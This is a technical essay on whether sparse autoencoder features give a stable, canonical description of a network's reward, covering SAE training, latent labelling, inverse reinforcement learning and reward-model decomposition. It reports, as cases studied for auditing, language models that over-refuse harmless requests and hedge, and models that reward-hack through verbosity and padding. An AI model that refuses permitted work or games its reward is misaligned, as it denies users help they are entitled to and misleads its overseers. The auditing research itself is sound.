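# Whether sparse autoencoder features are canonical enough to describe a network's reward

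## Sparse autoencoders, fitted rewards and the meaning of canonical

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long learned list. Researchers call the list a dictionary and each entry a latent, and name the latents by looking at the text that activates them. Since 2025 several groups have used these names to describe a network's reward, meaning the score it gives to better and worse outputs. The description is a list of named latents with weights, such as a positive weight for sound arithmetic and a negative one for rudeness. But training an SAE with a different dictionary size or random seed produces a different dictionary.

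Suppose an auditor examines a chat model that refuses harmless requests. The auditor fits a reward to the model's behavior, trains an SAE on the reward network, finds a latent labeled "hedging" with a positive weight, and reports that training rewarded the model for hedging. The auditor then retrains the SAE with a new seed, and no latent in the new dictionary has that label, although the chat model hasn't changed. Either the reported finding was an artifact of the first dictionary, or the new dictionary expresses the same fact through other latents. The auditor can't tell which by comparing the two lists of labels.

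The first half of this story has happened, but the retraining is hypothetical. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, fitted a reward to a language model that refused too much and found 19 latents that raised the reward unusually far on its bad responses. Seven of them had labels about deference and hedging. Nagilla, Manta and Jameson (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, report something close to retraining. They sorted reasoning transcripts into high-reward and low-reward groups and trained an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for those transcripts. A small subset of its 16,384 latents separated the groups with a silhouette score of 0.79 (1 means cleanly separate clusters and 0 means overlapping ones). A general-purpose SAE trained without the reward scored 0.01. The two SAEs had different training data, which is a bigger change than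 a new seed, and most of the separation came from whether a solution was finished, since 99% of the good completions had a boxed final answer, against 69% of the bad ones. Still, a reader with only the first SAE would have concluded that the network had a marker of good reasoning.

### From activations to latents

For each input, a layer of a network produces a vector $h$, called its activation. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. The working assumption is that each feature has its own direction in activation space. Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Overlapping features interfere little with each other as long as few are present at once.

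Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in very small networks, which fitted five sparse features into two dimensions as the corners of a pentagon. For large language models it remains a hypothesis, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. If it holds, an activation alone does not determine which combination of features it represents. With five directions in a plane, some pairs must overlap, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates, and infinitely many combinations of the five add up to any given point. Choosing among them requires a further rule, and an SAE prefers combinations with few active features.

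An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the activation into a list of $M$ latent activations, most of them zero:

$$f(h)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}})$$

The decoder multiplies each latent activation by that latent's decoder direction $d_i$ and adds up the results. Whatever the sum fails to rebuild is the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$:

$$h=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_{i=1}^{M}f_i(h)\,d_i+\varepsilon$$

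Training adjusts both halves to make the following quantity small on average over a large body of text:

$$\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,S(f(h))$$

The first term is the squared error, and $S$ is a penalty on activity. The researcher sets $\lambda$, which trades accuracy against sparsity, and $M$, which can vary widely. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on the same layer of 512 neurons.

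The common variants differ in the function $\sigma$ and the penalty $S$. The original ReLU version sets negative values to zero and penalizes the sum of the latent activations (the L1 norm). This penalty produces zeros, but it also increases with the size of each activation, so the SAE learns to underestimate the strength of every feature. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) drops the penalty and uses a TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero.

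*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) instead gives every latent its own threshold, a rule called JumpReLU. Suppose a latent's input is high when its feature is present and low, though not always negative, when the feature is absent. A plain ReLU lets the low positive values through as false alarms. Lowering the bias removes them but also shrinks the true readings. A threshold removes the values below it and leaves those above it unchanged. The penalty can then be a simple count of active latents (the L0 norm). Because a count has no useful gradient for training, the paper substitutes an artificial one in a narrow window around the threshold. This matters for a fitted reward because if a latent's activation is systematically too low, the reward attributed to its feature will be too low as well.

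Nothing in the training objective refers to meaning. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE that uses one latent per input. It could place a latent at every point of the space and reconstruct perfectly, yet have no interesting structure. A better score on error and sparsity is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the network's own features.

### How latents get their labels

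The latents of a trained SAE have no labels. The standard procedure, as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes it, has a language model write an explanation of each latent from examples of its activity, scores the explanation by how well it predicts further activity, and pools the scores. Cost limits how much of this researchers can do, and EleutherAI's Delphi system made the procedure roughly 150 times cheaper than OpenAI's first version.

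*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes in detail how SAEBench, a common benchmark, explains and scores latents. The program cuts text into windows of 21 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each latent, a judge model reads ten windows around the strongest activations and five more from a sample that favors strong ones, all with the active tokens in brackets. It then writes a short description of the latent. Another 14 windows, ten of them random, are used for scoring. Scoring can take the form of detection, where the model predicts whether a passage activates the latent anywhere, or fuzzing, where it judges whether a particular highlighted token does. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) cautions that the choices behind an explanation can change its score.

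Researchers differ in which texts they use to label a latent. The labelling prompt in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes ten documents on which the latent fires and ten on which it does not. Beigi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the 100 text spans that activated a latent most strongly, all from responses they already knew to be bad, and asked for the common pattern. A label made that way describes the latent's strongest activations in one kind of text. It is a poor guide to weaker activations, and to hedged sentences on which the latent does not fire. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scores well under OpenAI's early method, because that method mostly rewards covering the cases where the latent fires and barely penalises including cases where it does not. They add that this problem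 gets worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific.

### Rewards and inverse reinforcement learning

A reward function gives a number to each situation an agent can bring about. The usual simplification writes it as a weighted sum of measurements $\phi_k$, each with a weight $\theta_k$:

$$R(x)=\sum_k\theta_k\,\phi_k(x)$$

For a delivery robot, the measurements might be speed and distance from the curb. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from such a reward and looks for behavior that earns a lot of it. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) defines inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as recovering a reward function that justifies an expert agent's behavior.

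With a language model the behavior is text, and a convenient version of IRL compares the model before and after its reward-based training. It assumes that training multiplied the probability of each response $\tau$ to a prompt $x$ by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward:

$$\pi_E(\tau\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(\tau\mid x)\,e^{R(x,\tau)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $\pi_E$ is the model after it, $\beta$ measures how strongly training kept the model close to $\pi_0$, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A response that became much more common must have had a high reward. Beigi and colleagues use this relationship to train a separate reward network. For each prompt, they mix one response from the trained model with four from the original, and adjust the network to give the trained model's response the highest score.

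The equation also shows that behavior does not fully determine the reward. Adding to $R$ any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the behavior unchanged, because $Z(x)$ cancels it. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the weighted-sum version has a similar ambiguity, since many choices of weights lead to the same average measurements as the demonstrations. Most algorithms, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents them, add a criterion that picks one reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) instead describes everything about the reward that the data leave undetermined. Beigi and colleagues accept the ambiguity and ask only for a reward that explains the change in behavior and supports stable attributions to latents.

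Classical IRL treats the reward weights as uncertain but the measurements as fixed. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) states that the measurements are known to the learner or selected by it. Two analysts who disagree about a robot's reward weights therefore still agree on what "speed" means. When SAE latents serve as the measurements $\phi_k$, the measurements also come from a training run, and the analysts may have no terms in common.

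An auditor who has the reward model doesn't need inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), but still needs a dictionary of features. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of latent activations, taken halfway through the layers of a Llama-3 model. One latent, which GPT-4o linked to calculation and programming, has a weight of $+8.01\times10^{-4}$. *SAFER* (2025) applies an SAE to an existing reward model and counts only the latents with the top relevance rating as safety-related.

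### What canonical means

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of units as canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it includes every necessary feature) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). The chemical elements nearly meet this standard for ordinary matter, because chemists anywhere arrive at the same list, the list covers every substance, and no element is a compound of others.

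The hope that networks have something similar is older than SAEs. Elhage and colleagues observed that "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" does not, but found it hard to turn this intuition into a definition. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models really consist of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They left the question open, but took the recurrence of similar features in different models as a sign that features have some independent existence. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes and concluded that SAEs do not find canonical units of analysis.

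An SAE can fall short of each of the three properties. Its latents may not be atomic, because a larger dictionary can split or combine them. A "hedging" latent may be replaced by one for medical caveats and one for legal caveats, or may fuse with another feature into a latent for hedged refusals, and a weight on the fused latent does not show which part contributed to the reward. The latents may not be unique either, since two runs that differ only in their random seed can reach similar error and sparsity with different latents. The dictionary may also be incomplete. If it has no latent for a property that the reward depends on, the fitted list omits that property, and some of the score may come from the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$, which no latent describes.

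Absorption causes a different problem, a mismatch between a latent and its label. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for words that start with S, which fails to fire on "short" because a more specific latent for that word fires instead. A "hedging" latent with the same defect would not fire on some hedged answers, and an auditor who trusted the label would conclude that hedging had contributed nothing to the reward for those answers.

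### Three meanings of "the goal"

How much this matters depends on whether the auditor takes the network's goal to mean the reward function, the reward direction or a list of latents with weights.

The reward function maps an input to a score. Anyone can study it without a dictionary, for instance by adding hedging phrases to a set of responses and checking whether the scores rise. Beigi and colleagues tested their fitted reward at this level. Its rankings of responses correlated with those of five known reward models at between 0.81 and 0.89. New language models trained on the fitted reward won 46% to 49% of comparisons with the originals, where 50% would mean a judge could not tell them apart. This is good evidence that they recovered the function, at least on the kinds of prompts they used. It has no bearing on whether another SAE would have produced a "hedging" latent.

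The reward direction is a vector inside one particular network. In a typical reward network the last step is linear, $R=w^{\top}h+b$, and moving the activations in the direction of the reward head $w$ raises the score. Two networks can compute the same function with different directions. Elhage and colleagues point out more generally that, in a layer whose axes have no special role, applying an invertible matrix to the activations and its inverse to the weights that follow leaves every output unchanged. So $w$ depends on the particular network as well as the function it computes, but it does not depend on any SAE.

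A list of latents appears only when the SAE's sum takes the place of $h$. The score then becomes, up to the reconstruction error,

$$\hat R=c+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\omega_i\,f_i(h)$$

where the latent weight $\omega_i$ depends on how far the decoder direction $d_i$ points along $w$. Change the dictionary and every term in the sum can change, even though the network has not.

A toy example from Leask and colleagues shows the difference. The inputs are colored shapes, with three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary has six latents, one for each color and each shape. A larger one has nine, one for each combination, and is sparser because each input activates one latent instead of two. Suppose the reward is 1 for blue plus 2 for square, and active latents always have the value 1. The small dictionary's fitted weights are 1 for blue, 2 for square and 0 for the rest. The large dictionary's are 3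 for blue square, 2 each for red square and green square, 1 each for blue circle and blue triangle, and 0 for the rest. Both sets of weights give every input the same score. The statement "there is a latent for blue, with weight 1" is true only of the small dictionary, but "changing a red shape to blue adds 1 to the score" is true of both. Statements like the second, which stay true when the SAE is retrained with another seed, size or sparsity, are dictionary-invariant.

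In the reward model of Zhang and colleagues, the SAE's encoder is part of the network, so a new dictionary would mean training a new reward model, possibly with a different reward function. For an ordinary reward network like the auditor's, the claim that a latent called "hedging" has a positive weight is about one dictionary. The auditor can still check whether the network itself scores a response higher with hedging phrases than without them, even after that latent is gone.

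## How a reward is fitted over dictionary features

Researchers can obtain the weights in a list of latents in three ways. They can decompose an existing reward network, use human preferences to train a new reward on latent activations, or run inverse reinforcement learning with the latents as features. Decomposition computes each weight from the reward head and a decoder direction. The other two methods estimate the weights from data, and many sets of weights often fit the data equally well.

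### Decomposing an existing reward

Beigi and colleagues begin with nothing but text from two models, a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and the same model after reward-based training. The equation that links the two models contains the factor $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. This is why they give the reward network a guessing task, finding the trained model's response among $K$ from the original. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $\tau_i$ is the right one is proportional to the ratio $\pi_E(\tau_i\mid x)/\pi_0(\tau_i\mid x)$. Substituting the equation for $\pi_E$ gives

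$$P(i\mid x,\tau_0,\dots,\tau_K)=\frac{e^{R(x,\tau_i)/\beta}}{\sum_{j=0}^{K}e^{R(x,\tau_j)/\beta}}$$

Both $Z(x)$ and $\pi_0$ have cancelled, so samples are enough to train the reward network. But prompt-dependent constants cancel too, and the reward's scale is lost. Behavior depends only on the ratio $R/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model, and Beigi and colleagues leave $\beta$ out of the fit. Doubling both the reward and the penalty would produce the same network.

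The rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with known rewards come from this stage, which used 50,000 prompts and a reward network of 98 million parameters. The correlation was lowest for ArmoRM-8B and highest for UltraRM. The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but its results show that 0.89 is the maximum. The recovered and known rewards ranked the same response higher in 84% to 88% of pairs. They also shared 89% to 93% of the responses in their top tenth, where a badly designed reward does the most harm.

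The second stage trains a TopK SAE on the reward network's last activations, with an extra penalty for errors that change the score. Because the reward head is linear, replacing $h$ with the SAE's sum splits the score into separate terms:

$$w^{\top}h+b=\underbrace{w^{\top}b_{\text{dec}}+b}_{c}+\sum_{i=1}^{M}(w^{\top}d_i)\,f_i(h)+w^{\top}\varepsilon$$

The latent weight is therefore $\omega_i=w^{\top}d_i$. Beigi and colleagues keep every decoder direction at length one. Without such a rule, doubling $d_i$ and halving $f_i$ would double the weight without changing the reconstruction or the score. Even so, a large weight doesn't imply a large influence, because a latent adds $\omega_i f_i$ to a response's score, and some latents fire rarely or weakly.

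Nadaf (2026) uses the same formula in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models. The formula is safest at the last layer, where there is no nonlinearity between the activation and the score, so subtracting $f_i d_i$ from $h$ lowers the score by exactly $\omega_i f_i$. At an earlier layer, the rest of the network transforms the latent's contribution, and $w^{\top}d_i$ captures only the part that reaches the head unchanged.

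Nadaf measured how far direct contributions can mislead, using whole attention and MLP blocks (the two kinds of processing step in each layer) rather than SAE latents. For about 695 pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, Nadaf compared each block's direct contribution along $w$ with the change in score after swapping the block's output between the two responses. The average rank correlation was −0.256 on a Skywork reward model and −0.027 on ArmoRM, so the direct contribution was no guide to the effect of the swap. In the Skywork model, the gap between the two responses along $w$ reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the layers, so for a latent from the middle of that network, $w^{\top}d_i$ would probably miss most of the latent's effect on the score. ArmoRM scores responses on 19 objectives and mixes them differently for each prompt, so it has no single reward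 direction, and one fixed list of weights can only approximate its reward.

In the last stage of their method, Beigi and colleagues look for reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of answering better. This stage needs about 100 to 500 responses already known to be hacked. For each latent, they take the average contribution on these responses, subtract its average on ordinary ones, and divide by the standard deviation on ordinary ones. They flag the latent if its contribution is positive and the result exceeds 2. Where the known reward favored long answers, they flagged 22 latents. Eight had labels about verbose elaboration, six about restatement, five about unnecessary caveats and three about list-like padding. The 19 latents flagged in the over-refusal setting included the seven about deference and hedging, another seven about refusal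 templates and five about safety phrases.

The flagged latents were useful as a group. Their total contribution ranked a hacked response above an ordinary one 88% of the time in the length setting and 86% in the refusal setting. Retraining the language model on a reward that penalized this total cut its refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while it still refused about 90% of harmful ones. Both results concern the total, which another dictionary might reproduce with other latents. They don't show that another dictionary would give the same count of 19 or the same seven labels about hedging.

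No experiment in the paper addresses that. The ablations vary the number of comparison responses, the amount of data, the size of the reward network and the underlying language model, and they measure how well the method recovers the reward. Cutting the data from 50,000 pairs to 5,000 lowers the rank correlation from 0.89 to 0.79. None of the ablations varies the SAE's random seed or its number of latents, and the paper gives no value for either $M$ or $k$. Beigi and colleagues check their flags with a permutation test, which replaces the hacked responses with random ordinary ones 1,000 times. This tests whether the flags could be due to chance in the choice of responses, but it uses the same dictionary throughout.

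Changing the dictionary can change the number of flagged latents without changing the reward. Suppose a latent has activation 1 on 5% of ordinary responses and 60% of hacked ones, and 0 otherwise. Its score is $(0.60-0.05)/0.218\approx2.5$, which is high enough to be flagged. If a larger dictionary replaces it with two latents that each cover half of the cases, each scores $(0.30-0.025)/0.156\approx1.8$, and neither is flagged.

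### Learning the weights from preferences

Zhang and colleagues built the dictionary into the reward model, which they call SARM. They first trained a TopK SAE on 50 million sequences of web text, using only the activation at the end of each sequence, where they expected to find the meaning of the whole rather than of single words. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 this gives 65,536 latents, of which 192 are active at a time. They then removed every layer above the SAE, gave each latent a weight, and trained the result on 80,000 pairs of a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. The training objective is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of noisy choices:

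$$P(y_c\succ y_r)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[R(x,y_c)-R(x,y_r)]}},\qquad R(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\omega_i f_i(x,y)$$

During this training the SAE's encoder stays frozen, but the layers beneath it change. The same activations therefore still switch a latent on, but different texts may produce them. Zhang and colleagues label the latents after training, so the labels describe the finished reward model. But the dictionary is no longer a neutral inventory of what Llama-3 represented beforehand, since training may have moved a latent toward whatever helps predict preferences. The lower layers can also make a latent fire twice as strongly while its weight falls by half, so the weights are hard to compare unless the typical activations are also reported.

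In an ablation of the 4-billion-parameter version of SARM, replacing the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size lowered the score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preference judgments, from 73.6 to 68.4. This suggests that the learned latents help, but that a reward model can achieve most of the original score without them.

The score is a sum over latents, so changing one weight $\omega_i$ by $\delta$ changes the score by $\delta f_i$. The change is selective if the latent fires only on relevant text. Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing one weight leaves unrelated preferences alone by multiplying the weight of one safety-related latent by a constant. Scores rose for safe answers to safety questions and hardly moved elsewhere. The paper attributes this to SAE features being "approximately orthogonal", but orthogonality is not the reason, because the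 angles between decoder directions don't affect the change in score.

Orthogonal decoder directions don't make the weights reliable either. The data can separate the weights of two latents only if the latents sometimes fire separately or in different proportions. Suppose one latent responds to chemistry calculations and another to boxed answers, and every chemistry calculation in the data ends in a boxed answer. Preferences over these responses determine only the combined effect of the two latents, and the division between them depends on the learning algorithm. If the latents fire equally, a penalty on squared weights gives them equal weights. A penalty on absolute weights is the same whether the weight is divided equally or all given to one latent, so small accidents of training can determine the division.

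In SARM's examples, a sentence about code reuse and modularity appears under both the calculation and programming latent and one labeled "general advice", whose weight of $+7.63\times10^{-4}$ is nearly as large. How much of that sentence's reward is attributed to each latent depends on how training divided the weight between them. A third latent, labeled "ethical considerations" and weighted $+7.06\times10^{-4}$, fires on the stock closing line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask.", so its weight may reflect polite endings as much as ethics.

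Unlike Beigi and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues varied the dictionary. On the 3-billion-parameter model they tried five sizes, from 8 to 32 times the width of the activation, and the benchmark score stayed between 62.5 and 63.9. When they varied the number of active latents from 48 to 240, the score stayed between 62.0 and 62.9. They compared only scores, not weights or labels. The reward model's accuracy looks robust, but an auditor therefore has no reason, based on accuracy, to prefer one of the five lists of weights to another.

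Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, start from SAEs that other groups had already published for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They count how often each latent fires on preferred and on rejected responses, and select the 128 with the largest gap in each direction. This selection ignores how strongly a latent fires, and a latent can pass it by correlating with preferences without causing them. The reward head doesn't receive the latent activations at all. It receives the inner product of the activation $h$ with each selected decoder direction, and a small neural network turns these 256 numbers into a score. For directions of length one, each inner product is

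$$h^{\top}d_j=f_j+\sum_{i\neq j}f_i\,(d_i^{\top}d_j)+(b_{\text{dec}}+\varepsilon)^{\top}d_j$$

Only the first term is the activation that the label describes. The rest comes from other latents with overlapping directions, the decoder's bias, and the SAE's reconstruction error, so the sum can be large even when the latent is inactive. Because the final step is a neural network with a hidden layer, no latent has a single weight. The "hedging" direction might raise one response's score and lower another's.

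The accuracy figures in the table show that the choice of directions matters little for prediction. Each figure is the percentage of preference pairs that the reward model ordered correctly for Gemma-2-9B-it.

| Input to the reward head | Safety | Red-teaming | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent activations | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Inner products with random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
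| Inner products with selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| The whole activation | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Random directions did about as well as the latent activations, and the selected directions beat them by 1.4 to 2.9 points. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a reward is expressed in the network's own features. The best evidence for the dictionary in these experiments comes from new data. When Liu and colleagues used each reward model to filter text for further training, the selected directions produced slightly better language models than the whole activation, by 1.2 points on safety, 0.9 on red-teaming and 0.3 on truthfulness.

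### Latents as the measurements in inverse reinforcement learning

The third procedure drops the separate reward network and fits the latent weights to behavior directly. In the maximum-entropy version, the analyst assumes that the trained model has the form

$$\pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)\propto\pi_0(\tau\mid x)\,e^{\theta^{\top}f(x,\tau)}$$

and chooses $\theta$ to make the trained model's actual responses as probable as possible. The gradient of the log-likelihood is a difference between two averages:

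$$\nabla_\theta L=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[f(x,\tau)]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[f(x,\tau)]$$

If the "hedging" latent fires more often in the trained model's responses than in the fitted model's, its weight goes up. The fit is finished when every latent has the same average activation in both sets of responses. Two latents that always fire together get the same gradient at every step, so this procedure has the same trouble with overlapping latents as SARM.

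A Bayesian version returns a range of plausible weights instead of one answer. It starts from a prior distribution over rewards and updates it on behavior. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, explain why this was long confined to problems with a few hand-made features. The usual likelihood assumes that the demonstrator takes better actions exponentially more often, and computing it means solving for the best behavior under every candidate reward. Their alternative was to train a network to produce features $\phi$, freeze it, and write the reward as $\theta^{\top}\phi(s)$. They then used rankings of demonstrations as data. With $F(\tau)$ for the sum of the features along a demonstration, and $\mathcal{P}$ for the set of pairs in which $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$, the likelihood is

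$$P(\mathcal{P}\mid\theta)=\prod_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{P}}\frac{e^{\beta\,\theta^{\top}F(\tau_j)}}{e^{\beta\,\theta^{\top}F(\tau_i)}+e^{\beta\,\theta^{\top}F(\tau_j)}}$$

Because the features are fixed, $F$ is computed only once per demonstration, and testing a new $\theta$ takes little more than a multiplication. Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples of $\theta$ for Atari games in five minutes on a laptop. To apply the method to a language model's dictionary, an auditor would replace $\phi$ with the latent activations $f$.

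In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) apply Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to language models. They infer a distribution over the possible objectives of a model trained to be less toxic, and treat its width as a measure of how ambiguous the reward still is. The distribution narrows as they add rounds of evidence. They also use it to identify prompts on which the inferred objective can't be trusted.

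Sampling the weights $\theta$ from a posterior improves on fitting a single list of weights, since an auditor could report a range for each weight, such as 0.2 to 1.4 for "hedging". But the likelihood depends on $\theta$ only through its dot products with the differences $F(\tau_j)-F(\tau_i)$. One thousand ranked pairs supply at most 1,000 independent differences, so in a dictionary of 65,536 latents, the weights can move in at least 64,536 independent directions without changing the fit. The samples reflect only the prior along those directions.

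Every sample uses the same frozen features, so the resulting distribution describes the uncertainty about the weights, given the dictionary. Two dictionaries can each produce a narrow distribution even if their lists disagree.

### What behavior leaves undetermined

Uncertainty about the reward function itself would exist even if everyone agreed on the dictionary. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple example. An agent walks from A to B, and an observer can't tell whether it likes B or dislikes A. The general form of this ambiguity is potential shaping. Give every state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, with zero for the states where an episode ends, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ to

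$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Each step pays out the potential of the state it reaches and takes back that of the state it leaves, so over a whole episode everything cancels except $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the starting state alone. Since no action can change where the agent started, the agent has no reason to behave differently.

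Economists knew this before machine learning researchers did. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that, for an agent whose choices are noisy in the standard way, potentials of this kind are essentially the only part of the reward that behavior doesn't determine. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* adds a second ambiguity for rewards that depend on an action's random outcome. The reward can be higher for one outcome and lower for another, provided the average stays the same. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and notes that behavior also doesn't determine the reward wherever the agent never goes.

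For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and an action adds a word or part of a word. Each action has only one possible result, so averaging over outcomes introduces no further ambiguity among texts the model can write. Potential shaping still applies, but for a reward on whole responses it amounts to the prompt-dependent constant that cancels in Beigi and colleagues' guessing task. A reward on individual words can vary much more. The credit for a hedged answer can go to its first word, its last word or the hedge itself, and the model would write the same text in each case. An auditor who fits latent weights word by word could therefore find the reward for hedging on a latent for opening phrases.

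Preference data also don't fully determine the reward. SARM's objective compares two responses to the same prompt, so a constant added to both rewards cancels, even if it differs between prompts. Whether the data determine the reward's scale depends on how annotators make mistakes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* shows that if annotators err as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the frequency of their errors indicates how far apart two responses are in reward. If they never err, their choices give only the order of the responses, and multiplying the reward by any positive number fits those choices equally well. Real annotators fit neither description exactly, so the absolute size of a latent weight means little without an assumption about how they make mistakes.

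According to the same paper, an ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if all the rewards that fit the data give the same result for that purpose. Prompt-dependent constants are harmless for training a new language model, because they don't change how it will behave. They can matter when someone interprets a list of weights. Some latents in a reward network respond to the prompt alone, such as one that fires whenever the user asks about medicine. The term $\omega_i f_i$ for such a latent is a prompt-dependent constant, so behavior doesn't constrain it. The data therefore wouldn't support a report that the reward favors medical questions, however accurately the fitted reward ranked the answers. Beigi and colleagues prove that reward differences between responses to the same prompt don't have this problem.

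### What the dictionary leaves undetermined

Now suppose the auditor knows the reward function exactly. The list of weights can still vary. If some vector $v$ satisfies $v^{\top}f(x)=0$ on all the data, then

$$(\omega+v)^{\top}f(x)=\omega^{\top}f(x)$$

and the weights $\omega$ and $\omega+v$ define the same reward there. This happens whenever some latents are redundant given others, for example if "hedging" always equals the sum of "medical hedging" and "legal hedging". Potential shaping is different, because it produces rewards that really are different functions and happen to cause the same behavior.

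Computing the weights as $w^{\top}d_i$ involves no fit to preferences, but it doesn't avoid the problem, because the decoder directions are also fitted. When $v^{\top}f=0$, replacing each $d_i$ with $d_i+v_iu$, for any vector $u$, leaves the reconstruction unchanged because the added part is $(v^{\top}f)u=0$. Each weight, however, changes by $v_i\,(w^{\top}u)$. Requiring the directions to have length one excludes some of these alternatives, but that rule is adopted for convenience and is unrelated to the reward.

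Two dictionaries can also disagree when neither contains any redundancy. Suppose a reward network for colored shapes represents blue, red, square and circle as orthogonal unit vectors in its last activation. It represents a blue square as the sum of the blue and square vectors. The reward head assigns 2 to blue, 1 to square, and 0 to red and circle.

One SAE learns four latents, one for each property, and allows two to be active at once. Their weights are 2, 0, 1 and 0. Another SAE learns a latent for each combination. Each latent's activation is the projection of $h$ onto its direction, and only the largest is kept. The direction for blue square is the sum of the blue and square directions divided by $\sqrt2$, which gives it length one. Its activation on a blue square is $\sqrt2$, so a weight of $3/\sqrt2\approx2.12$ gives a contribution of 3. The other three combinations work the same way.

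| Input | Reward head | Single-property dictionary | Combination dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| Blue circle | 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 |
| Red square | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Red circle | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Blue, no shape | 2 | 2 | 1.5 or 1.0 |

On the four colored shapes, both dictionaries rebuild the activation perfectly and reproduce every score, though the second uses fewer active latents. In the first dictionary's list, blue has a value of 2 and square has a value of 1, but the second dictionary's list has no entry for either.

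The last row is a patch of blue with no shape, which was not in either SAE's training data. The single-property dictionary scores it correctly. In the combination dictionary, "blue square" and "blue circle" tie, each with an activation of $1/\sqrt2$, and only one may stay active. If it is "blue square", the score is $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\tfrac{3}{\sqrt2}=1.5$. If it is "blue circle", the score is $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\tfrac{2}{\sqrt2}=1.0$. The remaining 0.5 or 1.0 of the correct score is in the reconstruction error. Even exact agreement on the training inputs therefore doesn't guarantee agreement on new ones. Here, an arbitrary tie-breaking rule changes both the score and its explanation.

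The single-property dictionary is also redundant. Every colored shape has exactly one color and one shape, so the activations of blue and red always have the same sum as those of square and circle. Adding any number $t$ to both color weights and subtracting it from both shape weights therefore leaves the four fitted scores unchanged. With $t=1$, the weights are 3 for blue, 1 for red, 0 for square and −1 for circle, which still give 3, 2, 1 and 0. These weights suggest that squares add nothing to the reward and circles reduce it. The fit with the smallest sum of squared weights has $t=-\tfrac14$ and gives 1.75 for blue, −0.25 for red, 1.25 for square and 0.25 for circle. In every case, the weight for square is 1 higher than for circle, and the weight for blue is 2 higher than for red.

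Shehab and colleagues met the same difficulty when they fitted features and weights together. In their experiment, an agent on a five-by-five grid has a changing taste for two places, home and water. The method recovers the reward at each time as a product $U\alpha_t$ of features and weights. But for any invertible matrix $A$,

$$U\alpha_t=(UA)(A^{-1}\alpha_t)$$

so infinitely many pairs of features and weights are equally good. To compare their result with the truth, they had to rotate the recovered features toward the true ones first. They could do this because they had designed the agent. An auditor of a language model has no true list to align with, and can only fit the reward again with other dictionaries and look for what stays the same.

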